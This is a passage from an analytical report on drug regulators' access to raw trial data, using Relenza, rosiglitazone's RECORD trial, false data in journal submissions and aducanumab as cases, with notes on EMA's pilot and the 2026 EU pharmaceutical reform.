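He also had an explanation for the difference. North American patients used almost twice as much relief medication as European ones, with the Southern Hemisphere in between, and the benefit of Relenza was smaller where patients used more. If paracetamol already keeps the symptoms down, an antiviral has less to improve. Three trials cannot prove this, but the pattern is useful for doctors to know, and a pooled average does not show it.

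Styrt found further differences in the protocols. The Southern Hemisphere trial had no objective temperature requirement for entry, admitted only people who had been ill for 36 hours or less, used different tests for flu and recorded symptoms for a shorter time. The European trial showed a much larger benefit than the others. Her team had found a similar problem with two earlier trials, which researchers had pooled in a 1997 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The article described fever as part of the definition of illness in both trials. When the FDA's reviewers checked the protocols and clinical study reports, they found that the two trials had applied different fever criteria.

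Uhnoo noticed some of the same differences, including in age limits, duration of symptoms and definitions of fever, but considered the trials similar enough to combine. In 1999 the MPA presented the three results for infected patients as a range of expected effects, from 1 to 2.5 days. In 2001, on her recommendation, European regulators added the pooled figure of 1.5 days to the label.

They did this despite their own guidance. The EU's 2001 guidelines on combining trials advised against unplanned pooling and against using pooling to reconcile a positive trial with a negative one. The guidelines allowed exceptions only where the trials did not differ significantly and the inconclusive ones showed a positive trend. American and European guidance drew on the same international document, so different written standards do not explain why the two agencies disagreed about pooling.

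### The "trend" in the North American trial

Both agencies asked Glaxo Wellcome to explain the North American result and got much the same answer. The company called the trial less positive than the others, not negative. It noted that the result in infected patients was close to significant (p = 0.078) and listed secondary outcomes on which Relenza had done significantly better, such as cough, time with fever and average maximum temperature.

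A p-value just above 0.05 can reflect a real but modest benefit, so Elashoff checked whether the trend also appeared with other statistical tests and endpoints. In most of these analyses it did not, and the FDA's statistics team leader concluded that it would be wrong to rely on the trend.

The company had picked its secondary outcomes from a large number of tests and defined some of the outcomes only afterwards, so Styrt gave their p-values little weight.

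At the MPA, Uhnoo had also judged the trial essentially negative, though she accepted that some trends favoured the drug. Two of the 42 questions the agency sent the company concerned this trial and asked for an in-depth analysis. Glaxo Wellcome replied that cultural differences in reporting symptoms and taking relief medication most likely explained the difference. The MPA recorded the issue as resolved, but noted that the company had sent no new data to explain it.

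This exchange is the closest the case comes to a controlled comparison, because the two agencies asked the same company similar questions about the same trial. The MPA asked a good question, but without its own analysis it could only judge whether the answer sounded plausible.

### Patients at high risk

Most people recover from flu without treatment, so governments and doctors cared especially about the elderly and people with chronic diseases. Few of these high-risk patients were in the trials. The table shows how many days sooner infected high-risk patients recovered on Relenza than on placebo, with the number of patients in brackets. A minus sign means the placebo group recovered sooner.

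| Group | Southern Hemisphere | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| All high-risk patients | 3.3 (52) | 2.25 (30) | −0.25 (79) |
| Elderly | 10.25 (9) | more than 15.5 (12) | 2.75 (37) |
| Heart or circulatory disease | 7.0 (3) | −4.5 (6) | −0.5 (19) |
| Lung disease | 1.5 (41) | 4.25 (17) | −3.25 (36) |

None of these differences was significant. The seven-day benefit for heart patients in the Southern Hemisphere comes from three people, so one of the two medians is a single patient's result.

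The FDA's staff read individual case report forms and suspected that investigators had applied the definition of high risk differently, even within a single trial. The definition also varied between trials, since only the Southern Hemisphere trial counted people with diabetes-like disorders or weakened immune systems. Glaxo Wellcome again proposed pooling, citing an interaction test that showed no significant difference between the trials (p = 0.128). The FDA replied that failing to detect a difference does not prove the trials are alike. With 161 high-risk patients in all, the test could have missed quite a large difference.

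Uhnoo also found the evidence very limited, but thought it indicated a benefit. In its advice to doctors, the MPA then gave an average benefit of 2.5 days for high-risk patients, with a range of 2.25 to 3.25. Those figures roughly match the results of the Southern Hemisphere and European trials. The North American trial had the most high-risk patients and the only unfavourable result, and the MPA left that result out of the range.

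The first Swedish label, of March 1999, went further and said that Relenza had shown a more pronounced effect, in some studies, in elderly people and in patients with certain chronic heart and lung disorders. Among heart patients, however, placebo had done better than Relenza in two of the three trials. The common label that the EU adopted in June left the claim out. Mulinari and Davis infer that other European regulators had it removed during negotiations. If so, the procedure corrected the MPA's mistake within three months.

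Later trials gave different results for different high-risk groups. In one, Relenza shortened flu by 1.5 days in patients with mild to moderate chronic lung disease, and the EU added this to its label in 2001. Glaxo Wellcome also wanted to claim a benefit for every high-risk group, based on a pooled analysis of four trials (1.5 days, p = 0.005). This time Uhnoo refused to accept the claim for the elderly until a trial in that group had finished. The trial showed no benefit, and the European label has carried a note since 2001 that efficacy in the elderly has not been established. Her caution proved right, and it did not depend on access to raw data.

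### Complications, where pooling had a better case

The third dispute was about complications such as pneumonia, bronchitis and sinusitis, and the antibiotics doctors prescribe for them. The company reported these outcomes only for infected patients.

| Outcome, placebo v Relenza | Southern Hemisphere | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complications | 30% v 24% (p = 0.24) | 33% v 24% (p = 0.125) | 22% v 15% (p = 0.049) |
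| Antibiotic use | 28% v 26% (p = 0.58) | 17% v 11% (p = 0.21) | 15% v 11% (p = 0.16) |

Only one of the six comparisons was even barely significant, and it came from the trial that had failed on its primary endpoint. The MPA nevertheless cited that result in its guide for health professionals. In 2000 it also recommended adding a pooled analysis to the European label. In that analysis, complications fell from 29% to 22% (p = 0.004) and antibiotic use from 19% to 14% (p = 0.021).

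The case for pooling the trials is stronger for complications than for symptoms. Complications were less frequent on Relenza in all three trials, by six, nine and seven percentage points, but no single trial was large enough to confirm a difference of that size. The FDA's wording for the label, "no consistent differences", is an odd summary of results that all favour Relenza.

The FDA's better reasons concerned how the trials had collected the data. Its reviewers found from the case report forms that the check-boxes for recording complications differed between trials. The definition of a complication also grouped pneumonia and respiratory failure with sinusitis and sore throats. A fall in the total could therefore come mostly from fewer mild cases, and the numbers for each kind of complication were too small to support any conclusion. A reviewer with only a table of percentages could not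 have seen any of this. The difference between mild and serious complications matters because governments stockpiled flu drugs largely in the hope of preventing serious illness and death.

### The labels and the approval

The contradictions persisted for almost two decades, as a comparison of the labels up to 2017 shows.

| Subject | First Swedish label, March 1999 | EU label in 2017 | US label, 1999 to 2017 |
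|---|---|---|---|
| Length of illness, infected patients | 1 to 2.5 days shorter | 1.5 days shorter in a pooled analysis | Up to 1 day shorter in North America, not significant; 1.5 days in the Southern Hemisphere; further support from Europe |
| Length of illness, all patients | Not mentioned | 1.0 day shorter in a pooled analysis | Not mentioned |
| High-risk patients | More pronounced effect in some studies | Benefit in patients with chronic lung disease | No consistent effect in patients with chronic diseases |
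| Complications | Not mentioned | Fewer complications and less antibiotic use in a pooled analysis | No consistent differences |

In Sweden, the MPA's own drug information unit complained to the industry's self-regulatory body about an advertisement claiming that Relenza shortens flu by 1 to 2.5 days. The unit objected that many people who took the drug would not have flu. The company won by showing that the advertisement repeated the label the MPA had approved.

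The FDA approved Relenza even though its advisory committee voted 13 to 4 against recommending approval. One important argument for approval was that the flu virus might become resistant to the older drugs, amantadine and rimantadine, so the public needed an alternative. The application also contained two positive trials, the number the FDA then usually required. The agency stated its reservations in the label, telling doctors that the North American result was not significant and that the benefit varied between trials, possibly depending on the use of relief medication.

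Regulators in the United States and Europe both approved Relenza, but the FDA's deeper review changed what the company could claim in the United States. If Glaxo Wellcome had run only the European trial, no other trial would have contradicted its finding of a 2.5-day benefit. The FDA's reviewers could question that figure mainly because they had two other trials to compare it with.

### How much of the difference came from the raw data?

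Mulinari and Davis attribute the disagreement largely to how the two agencies worked. The FDA had more staff and a wider range of expertise, it routinely examined the original data, and its reviewers formed their own opinions on how to analyse the trials. The MPA's assessor had fewer means of challenging the company's arguments. This explanation fits the documents well, especially on the North American trend and on complications, where the FDA's objections came directly from its own analyses and its reading of the forms.

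Several other factors also help explain why the agencies' reviews differed. Of the three trials, only the American one failed, and the European one had the best result. The FDA had to decide whether Relenza would work for Americans, and its reviewers called estimating the benefit for them a dilemma. The FDA and European regulators might therefore have given the trials different weight even if they had used identical methods.

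Some of the MPA's decisions are also hard to blame on missing data. Its assessor knew that the North American trial had failed and that its high-risk patients had done worse on Relenza. The unfavourable results for heart patients were easy to see in a short table. At these points the MPA lacked scepticism, or the time to exercise it. Mulinari and Davis suggest that superficial knowledge of the trials may itself have made the agency more permissive, which is plausible but difficult to prove from files.

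The later trial in patients with lung disease explains part of the current difference between the labels. Nothing in the public record indicates that the company submitted it to the FDA to change the US label. On this point, the labels probably differ mainly because the regulators acted on different evidence, rather than because their reviews differed in depth.

The study covers only one drug, so it cannot separate the effects of data, staffing, statistical training and institutional culture, all of which differed at once. The labels for Tamiflu differ in the same way, which suggests a common cause, but the two drugs are too closely related to count as independent cases. The two researchers interviewed a former FDA reviewer, a senior MPA statistician and three academics who had analysed the trials. The company, by then GlaxoSmithKline, declined to be interviewed, as did the MPA's clinical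 assessor, who was best placed to explain the Swedish decisions. The researchers also accept that European regulators, despite their lighter methods, are not always more permissive than the FDA.

As with the antidepressants, the FDA's review did little to inform the wider debate. When researchers pointed out the contradictory labels in 2009, and again when the argument over flu drugs intensified in 2014, no regulator publicly explained the disagreement. People on both sides cited the FDA in support of their views. Neither side mentioned that the FDA had refused to pool the three trials, although its reasons had been on its website throughout, and both relied on analyses that pooled many more trials.

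### Europe tries out raw data

The Swedish way of working continued after the 1990s. Mulinari and Davis cite a report by Sweden's National Audit Office alleging that the MPA was short of resources and trusted manufacturers' analyses too readily. In 2015 the MPA handled more evaluations than any other national agency for the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates the review of most new drugs in the EU. *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials* reports the EMA medicines committee's account that, when the agency began its experiment with raw data, reviewers still worked mainly from summaries and clinical study reports, in a format that does not allow direct reanalysis.

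That pilot began in September 2022. According to EMA's *Information about the raw data proof-of-concept pilot for industry* (2022), it covered selected applications for new medicines and for changes to approved ones. Sponsors and national review teams took part voluntarily. EMA planned to cover about ten applications in two to three years and to use the data to check efficacy and safety, model how doses and drug levels relate to effects, and choose which trial sites to inspect.

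EMA's interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, gives the first results, covering the five applications included by December 2023. In a survey of participants, 83% of respondents thought that having the data from the start added value to the assessment, and 93% thought it added value to the choice of inspection sites. Respondents thought that the data showed them things they could not see in summaries, and that reviewers could answer some questions themselves instead of sending them to the sponsor. They found statistical reanalysis most useful for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits and risks were in dispute.

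These figures are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The report does not give the number of respondents, and with five applications it cannot have been very large. The survey measured opinions among people who had chosen to take part. Nobody reviewed the same application with and without the data to see whether the conclusion changed, a comparison the Relenza case accidentally allowed. Sponsors also have little reason to volunteer applications with problematic trials. The interim report recommended adding applications for which regulators request the data, which would partly solve this problem.

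National agencies that were not leading a review used the patient data to analyse the trials themselves, and drew on the results in their comments. When Relenza was reviewed in 1999, other European regulators could question the MPA's conclusions, but they would have had to obtain the data before they could do more than read the same summaries. When several agencies can analyse the data, a weak first review is less likely to become the opinion of the whole EU.

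By June 2025 the pilot had reached its target of ten applications. *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* (Psarelli, 2025) lists six full applications for new medicines, two for biosimilars (near-copies of existing biological drugs) and two for changes to approved medicines. Four of the ten concerned cancer. By then EMA had extended the pilot until further notice. It scheduled a final report for the end of 2025 and a follow-up report for the end of 2026. EMA, which ran the pilot itself, describes it as successful in a later text on its use of data.

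### Who will analyse it?

European regulators have the power to ask a sponsor for its patient-level data, but few used it routinely. The pilot suggests that a lack of expertise was one reason. EMA found that the national agencies had limited knowledge of the standard data formats and varied widely in their skill at analysing such data. They needed more statistical programmers, who turn patient records into analyses, more biostatisticians, who decide which analyses make sense, and more specialists in modelling drug levels and effects.

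Sponsors were better prepared than the agencies. The companies in the pilot supplied files in SDTM and ADaM, the two standards that the FDA requires, so a company that also applies in the United States has already done much of the work. The agencies differed on which software to use and whether to store the data centrally. Their method for sharing files with one another worked for a few applications, but the EMA expected that it would have to change for larger volumes.

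The pilot tested analysis by national agencies and by a contractor. Both methods worked, but a contractor with a fixed schedule and list of tasks was less flexible. That is a serious drawback in this kind of review, because Elashoff ran the alternative tests in response to a claim the company had made about its own result, and nobody could have specified them in a contract before reading that claim.

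The interim report found no evidence that the extra work had harmed assessments, though five applications added little work. It proposes simple descriptive analyses of every future application and a deeper examination of selected ones. Psarelli mentions complex applications, and those where the sponsor does not cooperate, as candidates for deeper examination. This is a sensible way to use scarce statisticians, but its success depends on how the agencies choose those applications. In 1999 the MPA considered the North American trial resolved. A regulator that relies on sponsors' summaries to choose may pass over the applications with unreliable summaries. The simple analyses would have to catch them. For Relenza, separate results for each trial and region would have been enough.

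### The new European law

The pilot was meant to prepare for a reform of EU pharmaceutical legislation that the European Commission proposed in April 2023. According to the interim report, applicants would systematically submit patient-level data with each first application for a medicine under the proposal. Reviewers could then see the data without first having to suspect a problem.

The reform has since passed. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position in September 2026, and the European Parliament gave its approval on 25 November, according to Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026). The EU published the new regulation and directive on 3 December, and they enter into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica,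 que se aplicará en su mayoría* reports that most provisions apply only from December 2028. Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) notes that the old rules continue in the meantime and that further EU legislation and guidelines will fill in the details.

Parliament and Council rewrote many of the provisions the Commission proposed, so the proposal does not establish whether the adopted law obliges sponsors to submit raw data routinely. The EMA's plans do not establish this either. Psarelli's slides of June 2025 refer to preparing for "potential implementation" and give 2028 as the estimated start of the new legislation, as does the headline of Pink Sheet's *EMA Eyes 2028 For US-Style Routine Submission Of Clinical Trial Raw Data*. Until the new rules apply, reviewers in Europe can request the data, and sponsors outside the pilot can wait to be asked.

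The compromise text of the directive (Council of the European Union, 2026) contains other provisions that affect how much a reviewer can do with the data. It retains the principle that European regulators should fully assess a medicine only once, which avoids duplicated work but leaves every country dependent on the quality of that assessment. It also keeps the sponsor's detailed summaries in the application and requires qualified experts to sign them. The experts contribute expertise, but because the applicant is responsible for arranging their signatures, they don't provide an independent check.

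The reform also shortens the authorisation procedure from 210 days to 180. According to the compromise text, this should not lower scientific standards. Mulinari and Davis warned in 2017 against judging regulators mainly by their speed, fearing that comparisons with the FDA's review times would push European agencies to spend less time on each application. Raw data could save time by sparing reviewers some rounds of questions, as participants in the pilot hoped, but reanalysis takes time too. The text's call for member states to fund their agencies adequately is in a recital, a passage that explains a law's aims, so the money for programmers and statisticians will depend largely on national budgets.

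## Rosiglitazone: checking a trial against its case report forms

The patient-level data that European regulators hope to receive routinely can only contain what clinics reported. The dispute over the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) shows what a reviewer can learn by checking the case report forms behind the analysis dataset. The dispute was about harm rather than efficacy. Rosiglitazone lowers blood sugar, and regulators wanted to know whether it also causes heart attacks.

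### An open-label trial of a drug already on sale

The EMA rejected rosiglitazone in October 1999 and approved it in July 2000. Cohen (2010) reports in *Rosiglitazone*, an investigation for the *BMJ*, that the agency had no new evidence when it changed its decision, but that it required the company to run two more trials after approval. One of them was RECORD, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) ran from 2001 to 2008 with 4,447 patients. About half took rosiglitazone with either metformin or a sulfonylurea, which are older treatments, and the rest took metformin with a sulfonylurea.

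The primary endpoint, a death or hospital stay from heart or circulatory disease, occurred in 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 in the comparison group. The hazard ratio, which is the rate of events in the rosiglitazone group divided by the rate in the comparison group, was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16). GSK had set out to show that the drug raised the event rate by no more than 20%, and the whole interval was below 1.20.

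In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and his colleague Kathy Wolski had already pooled 42 mostly short trials and found significantly more heart attacks among patients taking rosiglitazone. They had access to the results because a legal settlement over another drug required GSK to post its trial results online. RECORD followed patients for much longer, but it had too few heart attacks (64 on rosiglitazone and 56 in the comparison group) to confirm or rule out the increased risk.

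The trial was also open-label, so patients and their doctors knew who was taking which drug. To limit the resulting bias, GSK had a committee judge the events without knowing the treatment, as in CLASS. But the committee saw only the deaths and hospital stays that doctors at the sites reported and a contractor passed on.

Suppose that rosiglitazone raised the number of heart attacks from 60 to 75, and that doctors reported every heart attack in the comparison group but missed one in five in the rosiglitazone group. The committee would receive 60 cases from each group, and could judge every one correctly and still find no difference. This could happen without any dishonesty, since a doctor who trusts a drug may be slower to suspect it. The bias can also run the other way. After the headlines of 2007, some doctors may have looked harder for heart trouble in patients on rosiglitazone.

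The FDA had not reviewed the protocol before the trial began. Thomas Marciniak, a medical team leader in its cardiovascular division, later wrote that he would have rejected the design as "inappropriate and biased" (Medical Xpress, 2010).

### Marciniak reads the forms

In October 2009 the FDA asked Marciniak to review the heart events in RECORD. One patient's file ran to 1,438 pages and most others to several hundred, more than the agency's statisticians had the resources to go through. Marciniak read the forms of 549 patients, 278 on rosiglitazone and 271 in the comparison group. According to Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested*, they came from 56 sites. He chose 100 of the patients at random. The other 449 were patients for whom there had been disputes over how to judge an event.

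He counted 70 serious problems, including missed events, missing information and mishandled data. There was about one for every eight forms, and they favoured rosiglitazone by four to one. In eight cases nobody had referred an event to the committee, and all eight patients were on rosiglitazone. If such failures were equally likely in both groups, the chance of all eight being in the rosiglitazone group would be about 0.4%.

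Even eight could matter in a trial of this size, because a small number of heart attacks could change the result. Marciniak calculated that about 15 more heart attacks on rosiglitazone, equal to fewer than 1% of the patients who took the drug, would have turned GSK's result into a statistically significant increase, with a relative risk of 1.4 (p = 0.042).

Marciniak's count has weaknesses too. The eight unreferred events were not necessarily heart attacks. The 70 problems cannot be scaled up to the whole trial, because most of the forms came from cases that were already in dispute. Marciniak was also not properly blinded, a criticism the FDA's Karen Mahoney made in 2013, according to BioCentury's *FDA considering lifting Avandia REMS* (2013). NEJM's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013) quotes an FDA reviewer who wrote that Marciniak appeared to have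 blacked out the treatment himself and then reviewed the same files. A reader who expects errors favouring one drug may search that drug's files harder, which is the same fault Marciniak saw in RECORD.

GSK replied that an FDA inspection had found no systemic problems that would undermine the trial's data. Ellis Unger, a senior FDA official, took the concerns seriously but called the evidence of bias "exploratory" at best. Pink Sheet's *FDA's Marciniak vs. Unger* (2010) traces the disagreement partly to different views of the role FDA reviewers should play in analysing data.

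In July 2010 the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 12, with one abstention, against taking rosiglitazone off the market, according to the Endocrine Society's *Joint Statement for Health Care Providers*. One of them, the statistician Nancy Geller, said that judging all the events again would be one of the few ways to learn anything from RECORD. That September the EMA suspended the drug, and the FDA restricted it and ordered GSK to commission the new judgement Geller had described. According to Healio (2013), the US restrictions required doctors to submit forms on each patient and allowed the drug only for patients whose other medicines had failed. Prescriptions fell from 5.1 million in 2008 to about 12,600 in 2012.

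### Duke judges the events again

GSK hired the Duke Clinical Research Institute. *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues, 2013) describes the work. GSK sent the trial database and documents with the treatments blacked out, and Duke's staff checked that no treatment could still be identified. A computer program then searched the database for any sign of a death, heart attack or stroke, including events that nobody had referred to the original committee. Coordinators also read the paper documents and found 49 suspected heart attacks and 28 suspected strokes that the program had missed.

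After removing duplicates and false alarms, Duke's doctors judged 2,210 suspected events. Two doctors usually judged each event, and a committee resolved disagreements. The doctors applied RECORD's original definitions and, separately, new ones that the FDA was drafting. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) compares their findings with those of RECORD's original committee. The table uses the original definitions and gives the number of patients on rosiglitazone first.

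| Outcome | Original: patients | Original: hazard ratio (95% interval) | Duke: patients | Duke: hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 154 v 165 | 0.93 (0.74 to 1.15) | 181 v 188 | 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17) |
| Heart attack | 64 v 56 | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) | 68 v 60 | 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59) |
| Stroke | 46 v 63 | 0.72 (0.49 to 1.06) | 50 v 63 | 0.79 (0.54 to 1.14) |
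| Death from any cause | 136 v 157 | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08) | 139 v 160 | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08) |

The totals in the first row rose mainly because of how Duke classified deaths. When its doctors had too little information, they tended to call the cause unknown, and the trial's rules counted unknown causes as cardiovascular. The two groups of doctors disagreed on the cause of 52 of the 251 deaths that both had judged (21%), but the hazard ratio hardly changed, and it was 0.97 under the new FDA definitions.

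Duke's search also provides evidence against Marciniak's main charge. It found 11 heart attacks that the original committee had not counted, five on rosiglitazone and six in the comparison group. If sites or the contractor had systematically held back heart attacks on rosiglitazone that were visible in the records, the search should have found more uncounted ones in the rosiglitazone group. The bad publicity of 2007 does not seem to have distorted the comparison either, since the results up to then were much the same as the final ones.

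### What the second judgement could not recover

Most of the FDA's staff accepted Duke's work. Preston Dunnmon, an FDA medical reviewer, called it comprehensive and found no convincing evidence that anyone had manipulated the outcomes, according to MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data*. Three senior officials called the death figures reassuring. Those figures are the strongest part of the trial, because a death is hard to overlook and the investigators knew whether 96% of the patients were alive at the end.

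Marciniak remained opposed, and objected that GSK had supplied the data. BioCentury's *FDA defends RECORD data* (2013) reports his view that the company might have left things out and that the FDA should have sent the files to Duke itself. Nissen made a similar point to NEJM (2013), noting that GSK faced court cases over the drug and that Duke could judge only what it received. In these accounts, neither man showed that files were missing, but the FDA could have avoided the objection by handling the transfer. Marciniak also attacked Duke for taking industry money and for an unrelated scandal at the university. These attacks were much weaker, because they did not concern how Duke's doctors judged these events.

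Other doctors, working from essentially the same records, came to the same answer as the original committee, so GSK could fairly conclude that the committee had not produced the result by misjudging the events it reviewed. But this agreement did not show that rosiglitazone was safe for the heart. Duke's interval for heart attacks runs from a 20% reduction to a 59% increase, which includes the 40% increase Marciniak calculated.

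Judging the recorded events again could not recover events that no doctor had recorded. Mahaffey and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how many of these there were, and that they could not correct for other biases of an open-label trial. Follow-up for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths was incomplete for roughly 340 patients on rosiglitazone and 400 in the comparison group. These patients could have had fifteen unrecorded heart attacks on rosiglitazone, but also as many or more in the comparison group. Marciniak could fairly say that RECORD did not rule out the harm, but he had not shown that it existed.

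The FDA's advisers met again in June 2013. BioCentury's *FDA panel backs looser Avandia REMS* (2013) reports that 13 of the 26 voted to modify the restrictions (12 wanted to ease them), seven to remove them, five to keep them and one to withdraw the drug. All 26 said the open-label design left some risk they could not exclude. The FDA then replaced the limits on distribution with training for prescribers, according to Pink Sheet's *Avandia Review Endorsement Aided By Good Data, Cultural Shift On Safety* (2013). A large double-blind trial could have provided better evidence. GSK had started one, TIDE, but it had enrolled only about 1,000 of a planned 16,000 patients by July 2010, and the FDA later put it on hold.

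### False data in trials sent to a journal

RECORD was a single, unusually controversial trial, so it cannot show how often a closer look at the data changes a reviewer's opinion. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, reported figures on this for journal review in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020). He assessed all 526 randomised trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020, and had a spreadsheet of individual patient data for 153 of them. He looked for copied blocks of numbers, impossible values, repeated sequences and wrong calculations.

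He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44%) and in 6 of the 373 without (2%). He considered 40 of the 67 and 3 of the 6 so badly flawed that he called them "zombie" trials. His definition of false data includes honest mistakes, and the journal published two of the trials after their authors corrected what looked like minor errors.

The two percentages come from different kinds of trials. Until March 2019, Carlisle requested spreadsheets only when something made him suspicious, such as odd averages or an author's earlier record. After that, the journal routinely requested them from authors in the seven countries that sent it the most manuscripts: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Trials without spreadsheets therefore came mostly from the earlier period or from other countries, and some of the gap may reflect real differences in honesty or care.

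His breakdown by country allows a fairer comparison, though its counts differ from those in the text by a trial or two. Among all trials from the seven countries, with or without a spreadsheet, he found false data in 12 of 184 (7%) before the change and 50 of 126 (40%) after it. His suspicions about particular trials cannot explain the increase, because both figures include all the trials. Most of it probably comes from having the data, although he was the only assessor and may have grown more suspicious over time. The 40% figure can't be applied to large company trials like RECORD, because the typical spreadsheet covered 89 patients and many of the trials came from places where Carlisle thought oversight was weak.

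Checking a spreadsheet can also miss false data. Carlisle writes that he could rarely tell whether a single value was true, and found false data mainly through patterns. Copying rows to invent 50 patients leaves a pattern, but a doctor's failure to report one heart attack does not.

### The cost, and choosing what to read

These checks take a lot of work. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on one spreadsheet of 536 rows, and in other spreadsheets he missed false data until his second or third look. At 300 pages a patient, all of RECORD's forms would come to about 1.3 million pages. Duke used 22 doctors, as well as coordinators, programmers, statisticians, translators and a firm that searched for lost patients. GSK paid for the work, and the results came out nearly three years after the FDA ordered it.

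Access to the sites was harder to get. Duke sent them 197 requests for more information about particular events. The sites did not answer 74, replied to 81 that they had nothing more, and supplied new data for 42, which changed the verdict on nine events. Some sites had closed, others no longer had ethical approval, and some countries' rules blocked access to the records. The whole effort added 328 person-years of follow-up to a total of 25,833, or 1.3%.

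Regulators therefore read a sample. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how common errors are but can easily miss rare ones. If the forms of 15 of the 2,220 patients on rosiglitazone recorded heart attacks that never reached the committee, a random sample of 100 patients' forms, 50 of them from the rosiglitazone group, would have only a 29% chance of including any of those 15. For a 95% chance, a reviewer would have to read about 400 forms from the rosiglitazone group alone.

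A targeted sample finds more errors for the same effort. Reviewers can choose disputed events, deaths, dropouts or sites with strange results, as Marciniak partly did and the FDA does when it picks clinics to inspect. Such a sample cannot show how common errors are in the rest of the trial, and reviewers have to know where to look. Carlisle found that 84% of the trials with false data passed the usual statistical check on their published averages. Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, could not reliably tell problematic trials from the others by their outward features, although the problematic ones all took place at a single centre and tended to have fewer authors.

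Using both kinds of sample helps if the reviewer keeps the results separate and does not know which treatment each patient received. Duke checked its own work by reviewing random samples a second time, which changed one of 100 heart attack and stroke classifications and two of 25 death classifications. Marciniak's 100 random forms could have given a similar estimate of the error rate in RECORD as a whole, but the published accounts give only the total for all 549 forms.

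## Aducanumab: full data, and a dispute over who analysed it

The FDA's reviewers disagreed about aducanumab (Aduhelm), an Alzheimer's drug from the American company Biogen, even though they had the patient data from both main trials. The agency's neurologists believed that one trial had succeeded and that they could explain why the other had failed. Its statisticians believed that the two trials together did not show that the drug worked.

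The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain plaques, which are clumps of a protein called amyloid beta. Aducanumab is an antibody that binds to the protein and removes it, with the aim of slowing patients' decline. Course slides from the University of Washington (2022) list 244 compounds under failed Alzheimer's trials from 2002 to 2014, including 26 that targeted amyloid.

### Two identical trials, two results

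In August 2015 Biogen began two trials with the same design, EMERGE (Study 302 in the FDA's papers) and ENGAGE (Study 301). The patients had mild dementia or the lesser impairment that precedes it, and brain scans had shown plaques. Each trial randomly assigned patients in equal numbers to placebo, a low dose or a high dose, given by infusion every four weeks for 76 weeks.

The primary endpoint was the change after 78 weeks on a scale called the CDR-SB. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* explains that a clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates the impairment in six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The total runs from 0 to 18, and higher scores mean greater impairment.

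Biogen had planned a futility analysis, an interim calculation of whether a trial still has a reasonable chance of success. It used data up to December 2018 on about half of the patients, pooled the two trials and assumed that the drug worked about equally well in both. The trials looked unlikely to succeed, and Biogen stopped both in March 2019. Trial staff had kept collecting data until then without knowing who was taking the drug. In October Biogen announced that, with these additional data included, the high dose had met the primary endpoint in EMERGE.

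The table compares the high dose with placebo. The patient numbers come from *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* and the results from *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease*. Negative values favour the drug.

| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients randomised, all groups | 1,643 | 1,653 |
| Patients who completed the trial | 874 | 938 |
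| Difference from placebo (points) | −0.39 | +0.03 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.69 to −0.09 | −0.26 to 0.33 |
| p | 0.012 | 0.83 |

The minutes of an internal FDA council of senior officials include the 0.39 and the p-value of 0.83. *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), a collection from the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, reproduces the minutes.

In EMERGE, patients on placebo worsened by 1.74 points and patients on the high dose by 1.35, which is 22% less. The average benefit of 0.39 points was smaller than half a point, the smallest step a clinician can record in any of the six areas. The FDA's neurologists told the council that any change on this scale matters to a patient, but one council member thought the effect was small.

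Since the trials had the same design and almost the same size, a simple average is a fair first summary:

(−0.39 + 0.03) ÷ 2 = −0.18 points.

A rough calculation from the published intervals gives this average a 95% interval of −0.39 to +0.03 (by coincidence, the same figures as the two results) and a p-value of about 0.09. The combined evidence therefore fell just short of showing a benefit. If the drug had the same effect in both trials, results this far apart would occur about 5% of the time, which is unusual enough to justify looking for a cause. With Relenza, the FDA had refused to pool trials because their protocols and results differed. Here the protocols were the same, so anyone who wanted to set ENGAGE aside needed a good reason.

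### Did ENGAGE fail because of the dose?

Biogen's main explanation was a change to the protocol. Aducanumab can cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain, known as ARIA, especially at high doses and in people with a gene variant called APOE4. Biogen therefore initially limited carriers in the high-dose group to 6 mg per kilogram of body weight, while non-carriers in that group received up to 10. In March 2017, after the risk had begun to seem manageable, Biogen raised the carriers' limit to 10. ENGAGE had enrolled more of its patients by then, so fewer of its carriers received a long course at the full dose.

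This explanation is plausible, but the difference in dosing looks too small to account for the results. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that 29% of patients reached full dosing in EMERGE and 22% in ENGAGE. If only these patients benefited, EMERGE's average benefit of 0.39 points implies that each gained about 1.3 points (0.39 ÷ 0.29). The same gain per patient would have produced an average benefit of about 0.3 points in ENGAGE (0.22 × 1.34), but ENGAGE showed none.

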